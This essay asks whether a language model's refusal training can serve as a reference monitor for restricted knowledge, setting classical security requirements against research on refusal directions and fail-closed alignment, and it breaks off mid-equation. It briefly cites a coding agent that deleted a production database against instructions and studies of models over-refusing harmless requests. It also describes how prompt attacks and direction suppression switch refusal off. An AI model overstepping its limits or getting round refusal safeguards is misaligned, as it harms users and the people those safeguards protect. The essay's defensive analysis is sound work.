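# Can a language model serve as its own reference monitor for restricted knowledge?

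## What a reference monitor is and what it would guard in a language model

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach protected information, and allows or denies it. Operating systems use this idea to keep one person from opening another's files. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar problem because what they learn from enormous collections of text can include restricted knowledge. This is information that some or all users should not obtain from the model, such as hazardous biology or confidential records.

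Developers commonly protect restricted knowledge with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights, so a developer who relies on refusal is using the weights both to hold the protected information and to guard it. Computer security has had a standard for such guards for over fifty years, and it is far from obvious that refusal can meet it.

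The question matters largely because so many people use these models. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less* that over a billion people use language models every day, that the large providers serve them all from identical weights, and that the capability remains in those weights after alignment training and output filtering. At that scale, even a small chance of disclosure per conversation could lead to many disclosures. If refusal worked as a reference monitor, a provider could have good grounds for confidence in offering the public a model that contains dangerous knowledge. Otherwise, the protection has to come from checks outside the model or from leaving the knowledge out.

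### Anderson's report and its three requirements

The standard arose because the US Air Force, around 1970, wanted to process data of different classification levels on one shared computer, for people with different clearances. Until then it had mostly cleared everyone to the level of the most secret data on the machine and guarded the site and the communication lines. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel of specialists concluded that a perimeter does nothing against someone who already has legitimate access, whom the panel called the malicious user.

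*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explained that the term avoided futile arguments over whether the person was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee. The panel worried less about accidental leaks than about people who looked for flaws on purpose. Security staff said informally that accidental leaks happened less often on shared computers than with paper documents, and that whoever saw something by accident was usually harmless. A user who could write programs had the best tools for finding flaws, but the panel thought that confining users to a narrow query interface would reduce the threat but not remove it, since they could still probe the system with inputs its designers had not expected. A chatbot user, who also works through a limited interface, can probe a model in much the same way.

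The panel's defence starts from subjects and objects. Subjects are the active parties, such as users and the programs that run for them. Objects are the things they try to reach, such as files, devices and other programs. A table called an access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, defines a function ops(*s*, *o*) that gives the set of operations in the cell for subject *s* and object *o*. A request by *s* to perform operation *p* on *o* is legitimate exactly when *p* belongs to ops(*s*, *o*), and the monitor outputs only yes or no.

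Anderson used "reference monitor" for the concept and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that implement it, though later writers mostly use the first term for both. He required the mechanism to be "tamper proof", to "always be invoked", and to be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness "can be assured".

These requirements are now called tamperproofing, complete mediation and verifiability. A monitor is tamperproof if the party it checks cannot change or disable it. Anderson thought the reason for this requirement was too obvious to need much argument. Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every access. If a system has to suspend the check for certain programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamperproof and testable. A monitor is verifiable if it is small and simple enough for analysis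 and tests to establish that it works. Anderson equated this with being "capable of being proved to be correct". Without verifiability, nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

The report applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware did a kind of reference monitoring, using a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the hardware check failed the requirement of complete mediation. GCOS III itself didn't meet the requirements for a monitor either. It had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and it wasn't tamper resistant, since several teams had already broken in.

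Anderson also thought such break-in exercises were weak evidence. The "tiger teams" that ran them had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. But a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown, because the result depended so heavily on who was on the team. This matters for language models because much of the evidence about refusal consists of attempts to defeat it.

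The requirements are strict, but they are still in use, and engineers have come close to meeting them in full. Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor*, an entry in a current catalogue of security controls, repeats them almost word for word. In 2009, researchers in Australia published a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires.

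The concept explicitly assumes that the system has reliably identified every user, that locks and guards protect the equipment, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. At least the first two assumptions are questionable for a language model.

### The trusted computing base, and who decides and enforces

A monitor depends on other parts of the system. If an attacker can rewrite the operating system beneath it, or the list of permissions it consults, even a flawless monitor will enforce the wrong rules. The trusted computing base is all the parts of a system whose failure could break its security policy. Anything outside the base can misbehave without breaking the policy, so designers try to keep the base small.

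*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies this division to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers and command lines. The position paper, by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, puts the operating system, isolation mechanisms, policy and reference monitor inside the base. The model stays outside as an untrusted component, and the base must withstand it as an operating-system kernel withstands a hostile program. Good behaviour by the model is welcome, but the security argument must not depend on it alone.

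When refusal training is the only protection, the arrangement is the opposite. The whole model belongs to the trusted computing base, because any failure of the model can release the knowledge. The position paper does not fully settle the question for restricted knowledge, because it concerns actions. Opening a file or sending data crosses a boundary where other software can intervene, but an answer composed from the model's own weights reaches such a boundary only when it comes out as text.

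Security engineers also separate the decision point, which determines whether to allow a request, from the enforcement point, which carries out the decision. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The enforcement point intercepts the request and sends it to the decision point. The decision point looks up the relevant policy, which administrators keep in a separate store, and returns a grant or a denial. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the request. Linux follows this pattern. The kernel has hooks at security-critical places, each hook calls a separate security module, and the kernel acts on the module's reply. Administrators can change the policy without rewriting the application.

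When a language model refuses a request, one computation both determines the refusal and generates its text, and no separate component enforces it. Engineers sometimes build a monitor into the program it checks, but they then need a separate guarantee that the program cannot alter the monitor.

Baracaldo also distinguishes strict policies from fuzzy ones, and hard enforcement (deterministic, often with guarantees) from soft enforcement (statistical, without them). This is partly a defence of refusal, because a fuzzy policy such as "prevent hateful speech" can only be enforced softly, which is acceptable when nothing better exists. But Baracaldo considers it a mistake to use soft enforcement where a hard mechanism is available. In one example, a coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing; ordinary access control would have stopped it. Baracaldo argues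 that training a model to comply works better than only instructing it, but that the trained model is still a single layer of defence with a gap that no known method closes.

Policies on restricted knowledge can be strict, such as "Only the payroll office may read this record", or fuzzy, such as "Do not give meaningful help towards a biological weapon". With a fuzzy policy, someone or something has to judge each case.

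### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave designers a broader set of tests. They admitted that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and offered eight principles that experience suggested would make flaws fewer and less serious:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small enough for people to inspect it line by line.
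- Fail-safe defaults: deny access unless a rule permits it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: do not count on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, which different people can hold.
- Least privilege: give each program and user only the access that the task needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
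- Psychological acceptability: make protection so easy that people apply it correctly by routine.

They took two more from physical security and warned that these fitted computers imperfectly:

- Work factor: compare the cost of defeating a protection with the attacker's resources.
- Compromise recording: where full prevention is too elaborate, make sure that a breach leaves a reliable trace.

Work factor is sometimes easy to calculate. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which is a real obstacle to someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million guesses per second can go through them all in less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder argued, however, that attackers usually defeat a protection by finding a mistake in it, and that nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take. Reports of how many hours testers needed to get past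 a model's refusals call for the same caution, because they describe one team using one set of methods, and another team may be much faster.

Refusal training fits poorly with at least two of the eight principles. A refusing model answers unless something about the request triggers a refusal, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a mistake in that kind of mechanism tends to allow access, and that normal use may never reveal it. Refusal training also fits poorly with least common mechanism when one set of weights serves every customer. But Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles "serve best as warnings", so a violation is a reason to examine the design more closely and does not by itself show that the design fails.

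### A protected file and a restricted question

Suppose a clerk tries to read a personnel file on a Linux server. The clerk's program passes the kernel the file name and the requested operation. As *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the process, the kernel follows the name through a series of directories to the file, and a hook calls the monitor at each step. The monitor translates the program's identity into a subject label and the directory or file into an object label, then queries the policy store with both labels and the operation. The kernel opens the file only if the policy allows every step; otherwise, the program gets an error.

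Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to produce a dangerous pathogen, and the provider's policy reserves full answers for vetted biologists. The provider's software puts the question into the model's input, usually after the provider's instructions. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same weights can produce either an explanation or a refusal.

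| Element | Opening a protected file | Asking a model a restricted question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A program running under the clerk's login | A person, represented in the input only by text |
| Object | One file with its own location on disk | Knowledge in the weights, with no marked location |
| Access | A read operation at an identifiable moment | No separate event: every answer draws on the weights |
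| Policy | Stored labels and permitted operations | A document at the provider; in the model, a learned tendency |
| Monitor | Kernel code and a security module, apart from the clerk's program | The model's own tendency to refuse |

The object is the hardest element to find. Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that designers could divide information into mutually exclusive partitions and protect everything within a partition alike. They pictured a wall around each partition, with a guard at its door. The weights of an ordinary model have no such partitions, and it is unclear where one would draw them, since much of the microbiology in a dangerous answer also appears in a textbook answer. Refusal training supplies something like the guard, but it does not separate restricted knowledge from the rest.

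Without a distinct object, access has no clear meaning either. Rauba and colleagues ask what "access" means inside a language model. They propose defining privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach, and they alter a model so that an operator can widen or narrow what a request can reach. This definition is reasonable for the altered model, but in an unaltered model every request can reach all of the internal computation.

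The subject exists but is poorly identified. A login ties the clerk's program to an account, whereas a statement such as "I am a vetted biologist" is only more text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that language models process trusted and untrusted material as a single stream of tokens. A provider can check the person's identity elsewhere and tell the model the result, but the model must then apply it correctly. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, observe that models often blur the boundaries between roles. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) says the difficulty arises because models indiscriminately use whatever information is available to them, and proposes explicit permission labels.

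Linux's check and a model's refusal also examine different things. Linux decides after the kernel has located the actual file, because a name can come to refer to a different file between the check and the opening. Refusal depends on the request and whatever text the model has produced so far. This is closer to checking the name, since refusal has no equivalent of the actual file to examine.

Looking for files inside a language model may be an unfair test, since it has none and Anderson did say that subjects and objects could stand for almost anything. A provider could treat the finished answer as the object and its delivery to the user as the access. Delivery is a single event on the provider's own server, so software there can hold back every answer until a check is complete. This gives the system a proper enforcement point, but it does not make the decision easier, because something must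 still judge whether a given text reveals restricted knowledge.

### Where the knowledge sits and where the adversary stands

Restricted knowledge can be in the weights, as assumed so far, in the prompt context, or in an outside store, and how well a monitor could work differs a good deal among the three.

The prompt context is all the text the model receives for a request: the provider's instructions, earlier messages, and any documents the software has added. This material has clear boundaries, and an operator can remove it without retraining the model. But while it is in the context, only the model's own behaviour keeps it out of the answer, unless another component checks the output. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* therefore advises developers not to treat the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as a secret or as a security control. It is part of a widely used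 list of security risks published by OWASP, a nonprofit foundation. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of the list broadened the category to "hidden context exposure", which covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back.

The familiar case is an outside store that the model can query, such as a database or a document archive. Each record is a distinct object and each query is an event, so ordinary access control can refuse the query before the model receives anything. Because this protection ends once the record enters the context, the system has to check the permissions of the person asking, not just the model's.

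Adversaries differ too, chiefly in how much of the system they can reach.

A user of a hosted service can send text and read the replies. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that users of closed-weight models cannot reach the weights or the internal states. This resembles a case Anderson considered, a query system whose users can do nothing else on the machine. The panel thought such a system could be made secure on existing equipment if a monitor checked every reference to the data, although anyone who helped build the system could still leave a hidden way in.

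A customer who may fine-tune the model has more power. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a service in which the customer uploads pairs of inputs and outputs and the provider trains a specialised version of the model on them. Before training, the provider scans the data with classifiers and rejects any set that contains too much harmful material. The customer never handles the weights but does influence them, including the model's tendency to refuse, which is stored there. The nearest equivalent in 1972 was the user who could write programs for the shared machine, whom the panel feared most.

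Anyone who holds a model's weights, whether published or stolen, can run the model on private hardware and change any part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though it adds that many users will lack the skill or the motive. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* observes that access rules and controls on inputs and outputs cannot constrain someone who holds the weights. The reference monitor was not designed for this situation because it assumes the machine is physically protected. A database that stays on the provider's server remains protected even if the weights are public or stolen. For knowledge in the weights, the only remaining obstacles are the effort of undoing the refusal training and, if someone removed the knowledge beforehand, the effort of restoring it.

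## How refusal training decides what to withhold

Before safety training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. If someone asks it how to produce a dangerous pathogen, it may well write something like a textbook passage or a forum post, because text of that kind tends to follow such questions in its training data. After refusal training, the model usually responds to the same question with a short apology and perhaps an offer of safer help. Refusal training changes how probable each answer is, depending on what the developer rewarded.

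### What the training rewards

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests along with the answers they want, and for the pathogen question they want a refusal. Training then adjusts the weights to make that refusal more probable. For a request *x* and a demonstrated answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

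where π is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99 it adds only 0.01. So the loss rewards the model for making these particular words likely after this particular request. No term in it measures whether the model could still explain how to produce the pathogen, and the loss can fall almost to zero while that knowledge stays where it was.

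Developers usually combine this with preference training, as Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) describe in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation omits the scoring model and trains the language model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods let a developer express finer distinctions than demonstrations alone, for instance that a refusal with a safe alternative is better than a curt one. But training still rewards the text of an answer. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that the training examples are finite, but the possible inputs are practically unlimited. The model's response to a question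 outside those examples depends on how it generalises.

Deliberative alignment starts from a written policy instead. Models that reason at length give safer answers when the policy is in the prompt. However, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that including a full policy makes every prompt long and slow to process, and the model may still miss the instruction that applies. Developers therefore train the model to identify the relevant policy and reason from it without seeing it in the prompt, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. *STAR-1* (2025), a training set of this kind, has a policy for each of eight safety categories, with an objective and rules for responding. Its creators paired about 41,000 requests with the matching policies, to be used in producing examples that contain a chain of reasoning and a final answer.

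### Training a policy document into the weights

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy document itself in place of example answers, because a new regulation or usage rule usually arrives as a document long before anyone has collected good examples of how to follow it. The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the policy with each request, the student receives only the request, and the student is trained to answer as the teacher does.

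A separate, stronger model first reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. Many of these are useless for training, often because the student already handles them safely. To find the useful ones, the method generates one answer from the teacher and one from the student, then compares the probabilities the student assigns to them. If the student assigns a much higher probability to its own answer, the policy makes a large difference to how that request is answered, and the method keeps the request.

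For each request that remains, the student writes an answer of its own. At every token, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's:

loss = E[ Σₜ KL( π_student(· | *x*, *ŷ*) ‖ π_teacher(· | *x*, *C*, *ŷ*) ) ]

Here *C* is the policy, *ŷ* is the student's answer so far and E is an average over requests and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose, for simplicity, that the next token can only begin an explanation or a refusal. If the student gives the explanation a 90% chance and the teacher gives it 10%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the student's figure drops to 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

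The table compares PolicyAlign with two alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial requests that elicit the prohibited content, averaged over four benchmarks. XSTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous, so a low XSTest score means over-refusal.

| Version of the model | Attack success rate | XSTest requests answered | Score on a mathematics test |
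|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Policy placed in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

This is a good result for 50 training steps, although 15.4% of requests on the hardest benchmark still succeeded. Wu and colleagues tested only single questions in text, on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

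Once training ends, the student runs without the policy document, so editing the document doesn't change the deployed model. Changing a rule requires another training run, whereas a system that consulted a separate policy store would need only the edit. Wu and colleagues hope to make such runs quick and cheap, but they leave policy versions and conflicts between overlapping policies to future research. The method also provides no way to find and delete a single clause in the weights.

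Keeping the policy in the prompt would preserve a document that people can read and edit, but models would follow it less reliably. With the policy in the prompt, attack success was about 12 percentage points higher on the model in the table and between 3 and 5 points higher on the other two models the team tested.

### A probability for every request

Whatever the training method, the trained model has some probability of refusing each request. This is the combined probability of all the answers that count as refusals:

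P(refuse | *x*) = Σ π(*y* | *x*), summed over every refusal *y*

Wu and colleagues define success in similar terms. A harmful request should get an answer that the policy allows with probability at least 1 − ε, and a harmless one should get a safe and helpful answer with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small. Anderson's reference monitor has no equivalent of ε. It should always return the same decision for the same subject, object, operation and policy.

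The probability matters because the software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random. With a setting called temperature at zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and raising it makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Results varied between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. One request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Some of the variation, though probably not most of it, came from the AI judge that labelled the answers.

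The unstable requests, those where fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, were concentrated in certain subjects. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. This suggests that the model is most consistent where its training set a clear boundary, though 15 requests is a small sample.

Larger and newer models also vary in whether they refuse the same request. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters at a temperature of 2.0, which is unusually high. When a model refused a request at temperature zero, it also refused at 2.0 an average of 91.9% of the time. The paper's remedy is to check whether the model would refuse at temperature zero and, if so, keep the refusal. This raised the average to 98.3%. It makes the model's decision more repeatable but no more likely to be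 right.

For most requests, the probability of refusal seems to be close to 0 or 1. In Larsen's tests, over 70% of requests got the same label all 20 times on every model. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports an even sharper split, with almost no requests refused between 40% and 60% of the time. But that study tried most requests only about three times, in different wordings, so a rate in that range could hardly occur.

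A developer who asks a model for its refusal rule may not get the one it follows. Gondil had models predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, but only about 78% of the time for requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Models did worse at stating general rules. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policies on 45 categories of harm and compared these with 47,496 observations of their behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored from 0.25 to 0.80. Llama-3.3-70B stated that it would always refuse in 36 categories, but its behaviour matched those rules only 21% of the time. The best scorer, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave no testable rule for 13 categories. These models are no longer recent, and one also served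 as the judge, so the exact scores deserve some caution. Even so, Llama's stated rules failed too often to be a useful description of its actual policy.

### From recognising harm to refusing

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce as it processes the pathogen question. Each layer produces one list of numbers per token, often several thousand numbers long. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

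Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the last token of the person's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the software adds formatting after the request. At the end of the request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while at the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused lay among the harmless requests at the earlier token and among the refused ones at the later token.

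So for the pathogen question, the model first detects that the request is harmful and then moves towards a refusal. Much of this happens before it produces a word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to estimate the chance of a refusal. In clear cases, this estimate could replace generating the start of an answer to see whether the model refuses. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes refusal as a gate in front of capabilities that remain intact.

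### The refusal direction

The usual way to locate this change of course is to compare averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

**r** = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

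The refusal direction, **r**, is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless ones. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and three harmful prompts produce (4, 3), (6, 1) and (5, 5), with a mean of (5, 3). Three harmless prompts produce (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 4), with a mean of (1, 2). Then **r** = (5, 3) − (1, 2) = (4, 1).

We measure how far a new prompt lies along this direction by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in **r**, adding the results, and dividing by the length of **r**, √17 ≈ 4.12. The harmful mean scores 5.58 and the harmless mean 1.46. A new prompt at (4, 2) scores 4.37, nearer to the harmful group. Adding **r** to the harmless activation (2, 0) gives (6, 1), the activation of one of the harmful prompts.

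In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction linked to refusal in the internal activations of 13 open models. When they added this direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Later research has complicated these findings in several ways.

Models refuse most harmful requests, so the difference between the two averages could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. When they pushed the activations of a harmless request along a direction for harmfulness, the model's answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes models refuse. *HARC* (2026) reports the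 same separation in five model families.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that the harm and refusal directions are almost unrelated in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Directions are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Sarvam-30B's middle layers represent harm in nearly the same way in all six languages tested, with cosines of 0.9 or more. The change that produces a refusal comes in the last layers, and its cosine with the harm direction is at most 0.10. This change also builds up as the model writes, so in a reasoning model the outcome may be less settled at the end of the prompt than the results from Howard and colleagues would suggest. Such a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it, which is one source of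 gaps in coverage between languages.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what information the decision to refuse depends on. In OLMo-3, an open model with published training checkpoints, the representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and safety training only rotated it. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its nearest precursor. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see which parts affected refusal. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the model's representation of moral content, and the rest was little more than a single signal for harm. This test used 42 pairs of requests and one model. A less thorough comparison suggested that Llama's refusals draw on moral content more broadly, so the finding may not hold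 for all models.

### Refusing for different reasons

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or call for a professional. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. The directions were clearly different, with most of the cosines between them at 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 50 to 70 degrees. Yet adding almost any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and at high strength it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to statements that the model was confused.

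The team attributes this to a core of internal features common to all the categories, plus others specific to a subject or style. Separate work has found redundant features that become active only when others fail. Distinguishing a refusal from its explanation may be useful in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits example refusals into the statement that declines and the rationale that follows. According to Joad and colleagues' summary of the paper, training on rationales instead of stock refusals reduced refusals of harmless requests and preserved safety.

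For restricted knowledge, it matters whether a model doesn't know an answer or isn't willing to give it. An operating system can return different errors for a file that does not exist and one that the user is not allowed to open. Son, Kim and colleagues examined whether language models make a similar distinction internally in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026). They built 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, one request concerned something fictional or unsupported, so the model could not know the answer. Another concerned something real but sensitive, so the model should not answer. The other two were harmless versions that it should answer.

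Safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge had much in common. In three model families, the cosine between their directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to spot safety refusals was also right about 80% to 86% of the time on refusals for lack of knowledge. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two kinds separated mainly in the last layers, where refusals for lack of knowledge became associated with words about availability, and safety refusals with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

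If that is right, training a model to admit ignorance more often could also change how often it withholds dangerous information, and vice versa. The team raises this possibility but did not test it. The result also gives some reason to be careful with a model's stated grounds for refusing, since the model seems to commit to refusing before those grounds are fully specified.

### The case for leaving the decision to the model

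Refusal needs no added system, unlike a separate classifier, which takes up memory and computing time and needs maintenance. A model's tendency to refuse is part of its weights, so a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers has this protection from the first day.

Refusal training can also handle fuzzy policies, which ordinary access rules cannot express. Wu and colleagues trained models on policies for medicine, law and finance. On one set of legal requests, the average harmfulness of the answers fell from 3.9 to 2.1 on a five-point scale, and the model still answered 98.5% of the harmless requests. Gondil notes that Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another, whereas a classical monitor can only allow or deny the whole request. For the pathogen question, a model could explain how the disease spreads and leave out how to produce the organism.

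The main argument for using the model as its own monitor is that it understands the request. Any outside check on meaning has to work out what a request is about, which the model has to do anyway to answer. Results from Sarvam-30B partly support this, since its signal for harm carries over between languages with different scripts. But this understanding may not determine whether the model refuses. In OLMo-3, refusal depends on only a small part of what the model represents about right and wrong.

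In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) found a similar gap in behaviour. Across 18 model configurations, models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve compliance, but they often refused anyway. The requests posed no danger separate from the rule-breaking, so the figures may not apply to hazardous biology, where a developer would probably accept more mistaken refusals in exchange for fewer leaks.

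## Whether the refusal mechanism can be altered or switched off

Refusal training puts the safeguard inside the model it is meant to restrict. Security engineers have sometimes built monitors into programs on purpose, and as early as 1969 they were rewriting programs on a time-sharing system at Berkeley to enforce security policies. A monitor built this way is now called an inlined reference monitor.

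### Checks woven into a program

A monitor that runs in its own area of memory is well protected, but Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, pointed out two drawbacks. Switching between program and monitor takes time, and the monitor detects only events that cause a switch. For example, if a rule limits how helper applications may use a web browser's resources, the relevant events may never reach the operating system. Erlingsson and Schneider therefore built tools that insert the checks into a program's own code before it runs.

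In their system, a policy is a security automaton, a set of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a policy might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton begins in a state that allows both actions. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which has no rule for sending, so the added code halts the program if it is about to send a message. The tool first places a copy of the whole automaton before every instruction. It then works out which tests could matter at each point, deletes the others and translates what is left into ordinary code.

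Because the checks now sit in the program's own memory, the program might overwrite their variables or jump past them. To rule this out, the program must be unable to:

- change the variables that the checks rely on;
- get round the code that performs the checks;
- alter its own code or cause other code to run.

For programs on Intel processors, the tool adds a further check before every instruction that writes to memory or jumps. Erlingsson and Schneider give an informal proof that this is enough to protect the monitor. If some instruction were the first to corrupt the monitor, the check immediately before it would still be intact and would stop it, so no instruction can corrupt the monitor. For Java programs, the guarantee comes mostly from the language's rules, which prevent the program from naming the monitor's variables or jumping past a check.

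The Intel proof assumes that a particular compiler produced the program, so the compiler is part of the trusted computing base. The rest of the trusted software is only about 5,000 lines. But Erlingsson and Schneider doubted that either prototype could become a practical tool. Machine code consists of very small steps, so anyone writing a policy about larger events, such as function calls, had to reconstruct them from those steps. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, add that it is hard to be sure of intercepting every relevant event when the program's language has modern features.

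### What refusal training leaves unprotected

A language model does not rewrite its weights during a conversation, so a user of a hosted service cannot alter its code. The other two conditions have no counterpart in refusal training. The refusal signal is part of the activations, a list of numbers for each token, and every layer can read and modify any part of that list. The computation has no point at which an answer must wait for a check. The training loss does not penalise other influences on the refusal signal. The signal may still be hard to alter or switch off, but researchers can only find out by testing it, because they have no argument like the one about the first corrupting instruction.

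In a language model, it is hard to distinguish tampering with the monitor from giving it an input that it classifies wrongly, because a prompt both supplies the request and helps to set the activations that carry the refusal decision. In Linux, a program requesting a file supplies a name and an operation, but it cannot change the variables used in the access check.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) measured how much prompts can change those activations. Six published attacks that work through the prompt alone all weakened the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. In a version of Google's Gemma2-9B with extra refusal training, an attack succeeded 82% of the time and cut the refusal signal by 96.4%. Restoring the signal while the model wrote its answer stopped the attack from working altogether. Adding a random disturbance of the same size instead left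 the attack's success rate at 80%.

Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless questions, so restoring it would tend to produce a refusal however the model interpreted the request. This weakens the experiment, but together with the drop in the signal, the result still looks more like switching off a monitor than misleading it.

Engineers call a mechanism fail-open if it grants access when part of it breaks, and fail-closed if it denies access. An electric lock that releases in a power cut is fail-open. Ordinary refusal is also fail-open. In four models, direct harmful requests succeeded 1% to 2.5% of the time, but 60% to 92% of the time when Coalson and Hong suppressed the refusal direction. Other studies have found several refusal directions in the same model, but evidently these do not back one another up.

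### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Coalson and Hong's remedy, fail-closed alignment, gives the model several independent ways of refusing. In each of ten training rounds, the method finds a direction that the current model depends on to refuse and adds it to a list. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests while removing everything along the listed directions from the activations at every layer and token. Because the model cannot use those directions, it can reduce its loss only by developing a new one.

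The removal is a projection:

**h**′ = **h** − QQᵀ**h**

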